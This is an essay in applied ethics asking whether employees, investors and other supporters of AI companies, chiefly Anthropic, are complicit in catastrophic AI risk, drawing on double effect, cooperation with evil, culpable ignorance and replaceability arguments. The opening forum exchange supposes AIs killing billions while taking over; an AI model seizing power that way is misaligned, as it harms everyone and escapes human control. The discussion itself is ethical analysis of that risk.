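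In an online forum exchange about working for Anthropic, one commenter suspected that the company was responsible, in expectation, for more than a million deaths among people now alive. Its AIs might kill billions while taking over, thieves might use its secrets to build AIs that do the same, or stolen models might lead to huge wars. The commenter thought that people with a non-consequentialist aversion to causing damage should therefore object to working there. Another commenter replied that this was just the paralysis argument.

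A million expected deaths is not an extravagant estimate for someone who fears extinction. With eight billion people alive, it takes only a small chance of killing everyone:

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000

The reply is less convincing because the paralysis argument concerns unforeseeable harms balanced by unforeseeable benefits, while the first commenter named specific ways in which building powerful models could kill people. Someone could reject the paralysis argument by agreeing with the philosopher James Lenman that unforeseeable effects normally don't count, and still object to a danger that Anthropic describes in its own prospectus.

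The second commenter later added that most employees do not cause the possible deaths and only take part in a process that might. This is a poor answer to a charge of complicity, though it would be a good answer to a charge of killing. Kutz holds people accountable for taking part, and for Gardner it is enough that their work helps the process along.

MacAskill and Mogensen also argue that a person can be responsible even when someone else makes the final choice. They imagine an arms trader whose customer, a dictator, will use the weapons to murder civilians and could buy them from a less scrupulous competitor. They think the trader should refuse, because selling would make her an active party to the killing. But distance from the harm also matters, and *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a forum post, points out that we may blame an arms trader but not every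 supply chain that made a murder possible. An engineer who trains the next model resembles the trader, while the company's caterer is more like part of the supply chain.

### Helping with a lesser evil

The developer's best defence is that someone else would build something worse. Häggström says this belief helps explain the AI race, but he insists that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. Each new company since DeepMind could cite the ones before it. Häggström compares this to always cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all end up worse off if everyone cheats. His comparison gives a good reason to want an agreement to stop, but it does not show that one careful company makes things worse without one.

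MacAskill and Mogensen describe a case that might count against even a company that makes everyone safer. A town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients. The ambulance would improve every resident's chance of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it. However, this ambulance is built to drive over people who are in its way, whereas a careful developer is trying not to kill anyone. Ordinary ambulances speed through traffic and occasionally kill someone, and it is surely permissible for towns to run those. A developer that really lowered everyone's risk, and had no safer way of doing so, would have a strong defence.

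If that defence succeeds, it is less clear whether the developer's helpers are complicit in a wrong. Smith discusses a case from David McCarthy in which someone suddenly falls ill and takes a drug he needs from another person's stockpile. He infringes the owner's right, but he is justified, and some philosophers reserve the word "violation" for unjustified infringements. If a friend breaks the lock for him to save his life, she helps to infringe a right, but it would be odd to call her complicit in a wrong. She shares his justification, and perhaps the duty to help replace the drug. Likewise, someone who supports a justified developer for the right reasons is at most complicit in a pro tanto wrong.

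The friend could not use this defence if she knew nothing about the illness and broke the lock out of spite. An investor who cared only about profit is in a similar position, even if the company turns out to make the world safer. The defence also covers only what was necessary. If the sick man takes the whole stockpile to sell, a friend who helps him carry it is complicit in stealing what he did not need.

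This limit matters for AI. Suppose again that a careful company lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 17 percent. It could have lowered the risk to 15 percent by delaying a model, but it released the model early for the revenue. The world is still safer than it would have been without the company, but the extra two points can't be justified as a lesser evil, and people who knowingly help with the early release are complicit in imposing them.

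A supporter may agree with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, that no private company should impose such a risk. She can still use the lesser-evil defence, but she has to apply it to what the company actually does.

### If the catastrophe never comes

Hansson describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy transport crosses it. There is a 50 percent chance that the bridge will collapse, but it holds. If only actual results counted, she would have acted rightly, but hardly anyone believes that she did.

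Häggström gives the real example of the first nuclear test, in 1945. Before the test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them found this very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know that at the time.

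Philosophers call it moral luck when the blame someone deserves seems to depend on events outside her control. Luck should make no difference to how we judge the imposing of a risk. Two supporters who back equally dangerous companies on the same evidence choose equally badly, even if only one company causes a disaster. Another review in Jotwell explains that Oberdiek judges risks by the evidence a reasonable person would have after a reasonably careful investigation, and rejects Thomson's appeal to the facts as they turn out.

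Luck affects what people have to answer for. Thomson imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She held that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. Whether or not that is the best way to put it, she has a death to answer for that she would not have had with better luck. Supporters of a dangerous company are responsible for their part in the risk even if nothing happens. If people die as a result, the supporters are also responsible for their part in the deaths, even though their choice was no worse than if nothing had happened.

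They may be tempted to treat survival as proof that the danger was small. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk was 1 percent or 20 percent. If no catastrophe happens, her confidence in the lower figure should rise to

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 55%

which is barely more than she started with.

The danger is hard to judge before the outcome is known because informed people disagree about it. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that many people dismiss the danger because they find a rogue AI implausible, and so overlook how much destructive power even an obedient AI could give people. A supporter who has considered only a rogue AI may therefore have underestimated the risk.

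She also cannot simply choose the expert with the most comforting estimate. Hansson describes checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say that he knows it is unloaded, but if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse. The more there is to lose, the more certain one needs to be. If a supporter thinks that an expert who says 20 percent and one who says 0.1 percent are equally likely to be right, she should act on

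(0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 0.1%) ≈ 10%

If someone investigates carefully and honestly concludes that the risk is 0.1 percent, she may deserve little blame even if she is badly wrong. A supporter who puts it at 10 percent has to justify helping to impose a 10 percent risk, even if other sensible people are less worried and turn out to be right.

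## Good intentions, foresight and culpable ignorance

A supporter who hopes to prevent a catastrophe may foresee that her help could contribute to one, but she doesn't intend it. Catholic theologians spent centuries asking when people may contribute to harm they foresee but don't intend, and secular philosophers have adopted much of their vocabulary.

### Double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. In the usual example, one bomber destroys a military target, foreseeing that the blast will kill civilians nearby, while another kills the same number of civilians on purpose to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Defenders of the doctrine think the first raid is permissible if the target is important enough, but that the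 second is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence and gives Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, which has four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

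Plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect also require people to minimize the harm they cause, even if this takes some personal sacrifice. Meaning well satisfies only the condition about intention. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not defend herself by saying she only wanted to relieve the pain.

A safety researcher can usually meet the first three conditions. Suppose she studies how to detect deception in AI models. The research is good in itself, she does it to make models safer, and its benefits don't depend on anyone coming to harm. But she foresees that her work will also make the company's products more attractive and help the company grow, so she has to ask whether the research prevents enough danger to make up for this. The duty to minimise harm also gives her a reason to prefer projects with little commercial value.

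The terror bomber's plan fails if the civilians survive. An engineer who makes models more capable to keep a careful company ahead of its rivals is different, because her plan would go even better if the model never hurt anyone. She seems to intend only the model's power, even if its power and danger are closely linked, because she would gladly take the power without the danger. Philosophers have no agreed solution to the problem of closeness, which is the question of when two effects are too closely linked for someone to intend only one of them. An engineer who released a dangerous model to scare governments into regulating the industry would be much more like the terror bomber, since her plan would need people to be in danger.

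The engineer's difficulty is with the first and fourth conditions. If training a dangerous model is wrong, her act is not morally indifferent. The lesser-evil defence might still justify it, but only if the company actually lowers the total risk, and her hope that it will is not enough.

### The servant and the ladder

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned a proposition about a servant who helps his master climb through a window to violate a virgin. It held that the servant does not sin mortally by offering his shoulders, carrying the ladder or opening a gate if he does so for fear of ill-treatment, angry looks or dismissal. The Pope thought the servant gravely guilty even though, as Flannery (2021) points out in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, he need not want the woman to come to any harm.

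Catholics still cite the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori more than anyone on formal and material cooperation. For Liguori, formal cooperation contributes to the wrongdoer's bad will, while material cooperation contributes only to the bad action. Flannery argues that Liguori's distinction does not depend on whether the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim. A servant who carries love letters to his master's mistress cooperates formally, even if he does it out of fear.

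Flannery's modern example assumes the Catholic view that abortion is wrong. A medical student who opposes abortion hands instruments to the surgeon to avoid failing his internship. A receptionist who has never thought about the issue keeps visitors out of the room, as he would during any procedure. Flannery classes the student as a formal cooperator, because his actions make sense only as part of the abortion, and the receptionist as a material one. By this test, the engineer who trains the next model is like the student, however much she dislikes the race. A researcher whose methods would be useful whatever the company built is more like the receptionist.

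The test is hard to apply because the result depends heavily on how one describes the job. Liguori himself was inconsistent about it, and elsewhere he called holding a ladder for a thief an indifferent act. In *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, Oderberg (2017) offers a tidier system, which counts cooperation as formal only if the helper wants the wrong to happen and judges all other cooperation by the doctrine of double effect.

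Oderberg first asks whether the helper performs part of the wrong herself. He calls this immediate cooperation and thinks it is always wrong, even for a man who joins in a gang rape because he is afraid of the gang. Mediate cooperation means supplying the means or conditions for the wrong, for instance by handing over keys. It can be permissible, but the helper needs a stronger reason when the wrong is worse, when she is closer to it, or when it would be harder to commit without her.

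Oderberg's closeness is much like Lepora and Goodin's proximity, and need not be a matter of distance or time. In his example, a man who sets up a distant roadblock weeks before a terrorist plants a bomb is very close to the bombing if the terrorist needs only the roadblock and an ordinary day. He also argues that dispensability matters. If only one person knows a password, that person needs a much better reason to give it to a fraudster than someone who knows the fraudster could easily get it elsewhere.

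On this account, a safety researcher who publishes general methods is a mediate and fairly remote cooperator, and a moderate expected gain in safety could justify her work. A colleague who runs the last tests before a release is closer to any wrong the company does, though she may be able to stop it. The engineer who trains the model is an immediate cooperator. If training it is wrong, Oderberg leaves her no excuse, so to defend her work she has to argue that the company is right to train it.

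He adds that the helper's benefit must not come from the wrong itself. In his example, Tom gives Vincent money for a boat to be used in people-trafficking, and Vincent promises to repay him double out of the proceeds. Tom may not accept, even if he disapproves of trafficking. This condition is a problem for staff whose shares rise in value when a dangerous model sells well.

### What a good intention can change

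T. M. Scanlon thinks the doctrine of double effect confuses judging an act with judging the person who does it. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he imagines a commander who asks the prime minister whether it is permissible to bomb a munitions plant, given that some civilians will die. It would be absurd for the prime minister to answer that it depends on the commander's intentions. It depends on whether destroying the plant is a good enough reason for a raid that will kill those people. Scanlon says that we use moral principles both to decide what to do and to assess how someone decided, and that intentions matter mainly to the second use. He takes from Judith Thomson the case of a doctor who dislikes a dying patient and enjoys giving him a painkiller that will also kill him. She has a serious moral fault, but the patient should not have to wait for another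 doctor because of it.

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, replies that nobody has to decide what to do by inspecting his own intentions. A terror bomber already has a reason for bombing, and we can tell him that he may not act on it. McMahan also attacks Scanlon's claims that permissibility applies only to options we can choose between, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. Suppose a man could easily save a stranger but sees no reason to. If he cannot choose to see one, Scanlon seems committed to saying that he may let the stranger die. This is a good objection to that part of Scanlon's argument, but it does less to show that intention is what separates the two bombers.

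McMahan and Scanlon disagree about whether a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. A well-meaning supporter doesn't have to settle that dispute, because it concerns bad intentions. McMahan accepts that few people have ever thought a good intention could make an otherwise impermissible act permissible, and neither he nor Scanlon would let the engineer defend a reckless training run by saying that she meant well.

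McMahan also doesn't think a mediocre motive makes an act wrong. Someone who refrains from stealing only for fear of prison does nothing wrong, and by that standard neither does someone who takes a useful security job for the money. He even thinks a commander may send a skilled pilot who will bomb in order to terrorise, if the only alternative is a well-intentioned pilot who would probably miss. A career adviser might reason similarly about a job protecting AI models from theft, and recommend a competent candidate who only wants the money over an idealist who would leave the models poorly protected.

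Intention still matters in other ways, since it can turn material cooperation into formal cooperation, shows something about a person's character, and affects how much blame she deserves. A researcher who joins a developer because she fears what it may build deserves less blame than a colleague who finds the gamble exciting. But her good intentions don't help anyone the company injures. Flannery complains that the theory of cooperation concentrates on the helper and the wrongdoer and never mentions the victim, whereas Aquinas always asked how to compensate the person wronged. If criminals misuse a tool that a safety researcher published in good faith, she should help repair the harm.

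### Sincere mistakes

Supporters can also be wrong about the facts. McMahan distinguishes what is permissible given an agent's beliefs, given the evidence available to her and given the facts. Suppose an engineer believes her company lowers the total risk when it actually raises it. Her work may be permissible given her beliefs but impermissible given the facts. Whether she is to blame depends largely on whether it is permissible given the evidence available to her.

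Sincerity is too weak a test for beliefs about one's own complicity. Oderberg discusses a 2014 US Supreme Court case in which the owners of Hobby Lobby objected to paying for insurance that covered certain contraceptives. The Court asked only whether they sincerely believed that paying would make them complicit. Oderberg thinks it should have asked whether the belief was reasonable, because otherwise a pacifist could refuse to type letters of condolence to soldiers' families. People who sincerely believe that they are not complicit should be held to the same standard of reasonableness.

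On 3 May 1945 Arthur Coningham, a British air commander, ordered an attack on three German ships carrying about 10,000 survivors of concentration camps. About 7,800 of them died. Coningham did not know the survivors were on board. It seems unfair to blame him for their deaths if he had no way of finding out, but if he should have found out, he was culpably ignorant.

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that ignorance is culpable much less often than people think. *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009), a blog post, explains the core of Rosen's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

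1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it results from something else for which she is to blame, such as failing to check.
3. If she did not realise that she ought to check, she failed to check out of ignorance too, and the same question arises again.
4. The series can end in blame only at an act that she knew was wrong when she did it.

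Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement. Mason reports that Zimmerman also holds that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier culpable act. Rosen goes further and argues that we rarely have good reason to think that someone acted in full knowledge that the act was wrong, so we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

Suppose an engineer deletes a colleague's memo about the dangers of the next model because she sincerely thinks such memos are a waste of time. On Rosen's view, she is not to blame unless her opinion results from an earlier failure that she knew was wrong. FitzPatrick disagrees in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, arguing that people can be to blame for ignorance that results from voluntarily exercising vices, if they had the ability and opportunity to do better. On his view, the engineer is to blame for what she didn't learn if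 arrogance or laziness kept her from reading the memo, since she could have read it.

Rosen rightly recognizes that it can be unfair to blame people for missing what they had no reason to look for. But on his view, people can also escape blame by being incurious. An engineer who knows she should read the memo and keeps putting it off is to blame, while her colleague who never thinks about such things is not. FitzPatrick's view is more plausible, at least for people who are paid to think carefully and whose colleagues would explain the problem.

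Some supporters have the facts right and are wrong only about the ethics. An engineer may know how dangerous a model is and believe that her company is entitled to build it. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Rosen extends his principle to moral ignorance, so he would excuse her unless she was to blame for that belief. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), Harman argues that people can be blameworthy even when they believe they are acting permissibly. If a man cheats his customers, we would hardly excuse him just because he is certain that they deserve it.

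The dispute matters less for Anthropic's staff than for most people, since few of them can claim not to know about the danger. After Jacob Coxon resigned from the company with a public warning, Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees had confirmed some of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. An employee who reads this, thinks that she ought to reconsider her job and never does has failed knowingly, so she is to blame even by Rosen's strict standard.

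### An argument about character

Commenters argued about this in 2025 under Nate Soares's essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, which urges people to state their fears about AI plainly. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted people to go further and morally stigmatise those who lead, fund or work in the industry, arguing that people doing evil things should be called evil.

An Anthropic employee, called Drake by others in the thread, objected. Drake thought most staff at AI companies ranged from people of ordinary character with a vague story about doing good to deeply principled people trying their best. Drake argued that working at such a company took less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even if the effects could be far worse, because the staff did not believe they were doing that harm. Drake worked on making models more capable, believing that this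 work, done at Anthropic, reduced the risk of extinction on balance. Drake put the chance that this was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25 percent.

One commenter replied that ignorance does not absolve people of responsibility, and that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam should help to clean up the mess. Drake accepted that it was reasonable to accuse many AI staff of negligence or wilful ignorance, and said this was plausibly their main moral failing. In another reply, a commenter accused Drake of special pleading. The commenter argued that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligent AI could kill 8 billion, and that AI workers have already heard the warnings, some from their own chief executives.

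Drake's tobacco comparison confuses the harm someone may do with the character she shows in doing it. A closer parallel would be someone who makes filtered cigarettes because she believes smokers would otherwise buy deadlier ones. She might be badly wrong, and many people might die, but she would not be indifferent to their deaths. A third commenter similarly distinguished having done evil from being evil, and thought AI staff could be committing an atrocity without being rotten people.

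Ignorance is in any case the wrong word for Drake's position. Someone who sees a 25 percent chance of a horrible mistake has foreseen it and needs a justification for running the risk. Suppose the work lowers the danger by one unit if Drake is right and raises it by *h* units if Drake is wrong. On expected value alone, it is worth doing only if

0.75 × 1 > 0.25 × *h*

which means that *h* must be less than 3. "Immensely harmful" suggests that it could easily be more.

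Drake also said that failing to engage with the arguments was a stain on someone's character, though one that most people would have in the same position. Another participant replied that most people are not in that position, and that anyone clever enough to find the levers of power has a duty to use them properly. This reply seems right. Staff who think that what their employer is building could kill everyone have a stronger reason than most employees to think hard about their employer, even if it may be normal not to.

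### Due diligence

The same figures give Drake a reason to investigate. If *h* is 2, Drake's work reduces the danger by 0.25 units on average. If a careful inquiry could reveal in time that the work was a mistake, Drake would do it only when it helped, and the average reduction would rise to 0.75 units, three times as much. No real inquiry is so reliable, but one that detected the mistake only half the time would still double the original reduction to 0.5 units.

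How much a supporter should investigate depends on what she contributes and how much she can find out. Someone who buys a few shares should at least read the company's warnings and its more serious critics. An engineer who trains frontier models should know what the company has promised, whether it has kept its promises, and what would persuade her to leave. She doesn't have to investigate forever, but she shouldn't stop at the first reassuring answer.

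Her own judgement is also worth less than it feels. She may have a large salary, shares she would lose by leaving, and friends or a partner at the company. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that her job is good or harmful, and that she would approve of a good job 90 percent of the time. If she would approve of a harmful one only 20 percent of the time, her approval should make her 82 percent confident that the job is good. If the money and the friendships raise that 20 percent to 60, her confidence should be only

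(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

although she is just as sincere.

So she should give extra weight to the views of people who gain nothing by her staying, and of insiders who speak against their own interests. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, writing in a personal capacity, said that the more senior employees at AI companies are, the more concerned they tend to be. Senior staff usually know more and have more money at stake, so their alarm is harder to dismiss than their reassurance would be.

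It can still be acceptable to take a job that might bias one's judgement. In another online exchange about Anthropic, one participant insisted that the staff have a strong obligation to find out whether the company is working towards something terrible. The other had agreed at 23 to work on a secret project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, knowing that this was risky for one's judgement, and still thought such risks were sometimes worth taking. That view is reasonable, especially as the institute made some effort to reduce the risks.

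The best time for a recruit to take precautions is before her first pay cheque. She can write down what would make her resign and give a copy to a friend who distrusts the company. If she knows that the job will cloud her judgement and that she ought to guard against this, but does nothing, she is to blame for the ignorance that follows, even on Rosen's and Zimmerman's accounts.

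## "Someone else would do it": replaceability and small contributions

A supporter may admit that the company she supports is dangerous and still say that her own contribution makes no difference. She could mean that someone else would have taken her place, or that the money or work she contributes is too small to matter. Either can be true without the other, though people often treat them as the same excuse. A start-up's first engineer may do a great deal of the work even if another candidate would have done it just as well. Someone who buys a single share contributes almost nothing, even if no one else would have bought it.

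Glover separates the two in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish version of his 1975 paper. He describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same. If the excuse works for the scientist, it is hard to think of a wicked job it would not cover.

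### Contributions too small to notice

Some contributions look small only when compared with the whole problem. Glover notes that people who could save one person from starving may despair because the famine will continue, even though the rescue matters just as much to the person rescued. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023) makes the same point: "Small effects are still effects." With 8.2 billion people alive, a researcher who changes the chance of human extinction by only one in 100,000 causes or prevents 82,000 deaths in expectation.

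Other contributions really are too small for anyone to notice. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would miss a single bean, so the bandits believe they have done nothing wrong, but together they have taken the same 10,000 beans. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

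In a harsher version from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers used to torment one victim each, by turning a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as they did before. He is inclined to believe that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, but since many people deny this, he prefers to say that each torturer is wrong to join a group that together inflicts great suffering.

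The hunger and pain in these cases come in degrees, so many tiny increases can add up to a large one. Extinction from AI does not come in degrees, so a small contribution to the danger can matter only by slightly changing the probability. Parfit thinks it is a mistake to ignore such changes when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer should worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If many reactors have many parts that each carry such a chance every day, ignoring all of these chances will soon lead to a catastrophe.

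A supporter also can't calculate the harm she does as her share of the total. Parfit imagines 100 miners trapped by rising water, whom four people can save by standing on a platform. If a fifth person joins them, her share of the rescue is 20 lives, but she should save ten people elsewhere instead, because the four will save the miners without her. Similarly, an investor who supplies 1 percent of a company's money does not necessarily do 1 percent of its harm. She may do none of it, or she may make the difference to all of it if the company would have collapsed without her.

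### The chance of tipping the balance

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, recommends expected value as the way to assess most small contributions. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises, but one in every 25 triggers an order for a whole crate. A shopper who has no idea how many chickens the butcher has sold should therefore expect her purchase to add

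1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

The size of the crate makes no difference, because with a bigger crate her purchase is less likely to be decisive but does more harm if it is. By the same reasoning, a developer may need a certain sum before it can train its next model, and an investor who doesn't know whether her money will be decisive can't assume it won't be. Kagan concedes that this calculation fails in cases like the torturers', where no single act can trigger a noticeable harm, and that those cases need a more complicated answer.

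Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that the expected effect of one purchase need not equal the average effect of all of them. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 5,000 more the next month only if he sold over 18,000. For a purchase to add one T-shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the 18,001st. A customer who knows Richard's sales figures can tell that the chance is far smaller, so buying a T-shirt has almost no expected effect on how many he prints.

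Real companies can have similar buffers. Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, notes that the meat company Tyson produced about 40.9 million chickens a week in its 2013 financial year. If Tyson cut production only when sales fell 5 percent short, the shortfall would have to reach about 8 million chickens, and one shopper's decision would have only a tiny chance of triggering the cut. Even then, Tyson might advertise more or find new customers instead of raising fewer chickens. Some philosophers still defend the expected-value reply. Norcross argues that the attacks on his and Kagan's calculations fail, and Nye defends the approach for people deciding whether to reduce their environmental impact.

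Kagan is right that a supporter cannot dismiss a small chance of doing great harm. Budolfson and Nefsky are also right that she cannot assume her expected effect equals the average effect per contribution. It may be lower or higher. The lead investor in Anthropic's first large funding round may have had a disproportionately large effect for the amount he invested, but someone who buys ten shares now that the company is listed will almost certainly not change what it builds.

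Budolfson admits that this reasoning can have ugly results. Farmers could make each purchase harmless by deliberately raising and wasting more chickens, which would inflict more suffering. A dangerous developer could likewise make each small supporter's contribution harmless by hoarding more money than it needs, but this would hardly give anyone a better reason to support it.

Nefsky (2016) argues in *Featured Philosop-her* that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as its contribution is not superfluous. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, which is too little to notice. *What Is the Point of Helping?* explains that, on Nefsky's view, each person still has a moral reason to pour, because doing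 so could help relieve the men's thirst. If the cart is already full, another pint would be superfluous, because it would only spill down the drain.

This describes work on a large team well. An engineer who fixes one of ten thousand faults in a training system has helped to build the model, even if the company would have trained it on the same day without her. But a supporter who wants to weigh her part in the danger against the good she hopes to do needs to know more than whether she helped. She also has to estimate how much her help matters.

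### When someone is waiting to take your place

A large contribution can also make no difference if someone else would have made it. In one of Parfit's examples, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say the man would have died anyway. It would be absurd to excuse them both, and Parfit says that each acts wrongly because together they kill him.

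Parfit is more lenient in a case that resembles the careful developer's defence. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man, at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because the man would have died anyway and Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him. If Y would have killed the man whatever X did, Parfit thinks both act wrongly.

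Someone who would not support any AI developer if nobody else were building dangerous AI is like the Y who saves a life, since she is responding to a danger that others created. An investor who would have put his money in regardless cannot claim this, even if ten other investors were ready to replace him. But the comparison holds only if the disaster is coming anyway and her help doesn't bring it closer. The poisoned man had minutes to live, whereas humanity may have a long future if people stop building dangerous models, and a supporter who shortens that future harms everyone.

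Glover thinks the scientist should also consider the side effects of taking the job. If he refuses, he may find more useful research to do, while the other applicants may not care whether their research is useful. His refusal may make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. An applicant who failed to get the job has none of these effects. Anthropic could not undo Jacob Coxon's public warning by hiring a replacement.

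These side effects can also build on themselves. Glover compares them to a run on a currency, where each person who sells makes others more likely to sell. A few principled resignations might encourage many more, or they might remove the cautious staff and leave the company to people who never worried. Glover concedes that side effects don't always count against taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers may do more good by accepting, even when all the side effects are counted.

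### Replaceability in career choice

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses replaceability to defend some jobs that most people consider unethical. In his example, Sophie could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, she saves only one more a week by taking the job. If she instead takes a highly paid job and donates most of her salary to good charities, she gives away money that her replacement would probably have kept.

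The same reasoning can apply if the highly paid job is at a petrochemical company. Someone else would otherwise do the work and cause about as much pollution, so Sophie makes nobody worse off by taking the job, and her donations make other people better off. MacAskill compares her to Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

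MacAskill does not extend the argument to hit men or concentration camp guards, because the moral reasons against those jobs are too strong. His defence of Sophie also depends on her donating, doing less harm than her replacement would, or both. It therefore does not cover an engineer at an AI company who donates nothing and does the job the same way the next candidate would have.

A brilliant engineer may also do more harm at a dangerous company than the next candidate would, because employers try to hire the best person they can find. If Sophie would save one more life a week at a charity than the runner-up, the engineer would presumably speed up the company more than the runner-up there. She could avoid this by deliberately working badly, as Schindler did, but then she would have to deceive her colleagues for years. Glover warns that someone who builds one part of his life on lies may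 find it hard to keep them out of the rest.

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, later took the more cautious position on jobs that mainly speed up an AI company. Its caution is sensible even when a company has plenty of applicants, because taking a job rarely just replaces one person with another.

MacAskill notes that replacement can be more complicated than in his examples, and labour economics helps to explain why. Companies do not have a fixed number of posts. When one more qualified engineer looks for work, pay falls very slightly, so companies hire a few more people than they would have done, while some other candidates choose a different career. In a simple model of a competitive market, the share of her contribution that other people would have made without her is

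share replaced = *s* / (*s* + *d*)

When pay rises by 1 percent, the number of qualified candidates rises by *s* percent and the number of people companies want to hire falls by *d* percent. If good candidates are plentiful, *s* might be 9 and *d* might be 1, and other people would replace 90 percent of what she does. If talent is scarce and higher pay attracts few extra candidates, *s* might be 0.5, and with *d* still at 1, other people would replace a third of what she does.

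Capital works similarly, except that investors demand a return instead of pay. A company whose shares are in high demand can replace almost any buyer, but an unusual new company with no product may struggle to replace its first large investor. Early supporters therefore have a weaker claim to be replaceable than later ones, even though they are more likely to have heard that someone else would gladly have invested.

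In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticises the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement because whoever takes the job leaves another one for somebody else to fill, which starts a chain of replacements. If an engineer turns down a careful AI company and it hires someone from a reckless rival, her refusal may slow the rival down. If it instead hires a hospital programmer, the AI industry is no smaller and the hospital has to look for a new programmer.

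### Forty-one thousand expected deaths

Some invented numbers show how much replaceability can change and how much it leaves alone. A company adds half a percentage point to the risk of human extinction. One supporter supplies 1 percent of its resources, and if she had refused, other people would have supplied 90 percent of that. There are 8.2 billion people alive. If the added risk is proportional to the company's resources, the expected number of deaths that her support causes is

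0.005 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 8,200,000,000 = 41,000

If nobody would have replaced her, the figure would be 410,000. Replaceability reduces the expected harm by nine-tenths, but the remainder is about equal to the population of Monaco, and it excludes everyone who would have been born later.

If the company instead lowers the risk by half a point, the same calculation shows that her support saves 41,000 lives in expectation. Replaceability cannot tell her which of these is true, because it shrinks the benefit by as much as the harm. If *p* is the probability that the company raises the risk by half a point, and it otherwise lowers the risk by half a point, then

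expected deaths = (2*p* − 1) × 41,000

Her support leads to 4,100 more deaths if the probability is 55 percent, but 4,100 fewer if it is 45 percent. Few people could confidently say which probability is closer to the truth, because they would have to predict how rivals, governments and the company itself will behave. A supporter who gives an exact number of lives saved is therefore claiming to know much more than she does.

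The sign of her effect can also change if her replacements would have done more harm. Suppose the company raises the risk, and each dollar from the replacements would have done *r* times as much harm as a dollar from her. Her support then causes 410,000 × (1 − 0.9*r*) expected deaths. If *r* is 1.2, she saves 32,800 lives in expectation, even though the company is harmful. Jaan Tallinn's hope of displacing money from careless investors depends on a difference of this kind. But if *r* is only 1.1, she still causes 4,100 expected deaths. Good motives are not enough, because her money has to make the company behave better than other people's money would have.

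### What if everyone reasoned this way?

A supporter who doubts she can make such estimates may instead ask what everyone in her position should do. Rule consequentialists believe an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. If everyone accepted a rule against helping to build dangerous AI, no company could build it, so the rule seems to forbid support even from someone who is easy to replace.

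Kagan notes that this approach is in tension with the idea that an act's own consequences make it right or wrong. Glover has a more practical worry. A country that disarms because the world would be safer if every country did may be destroyed if it disarms alone.

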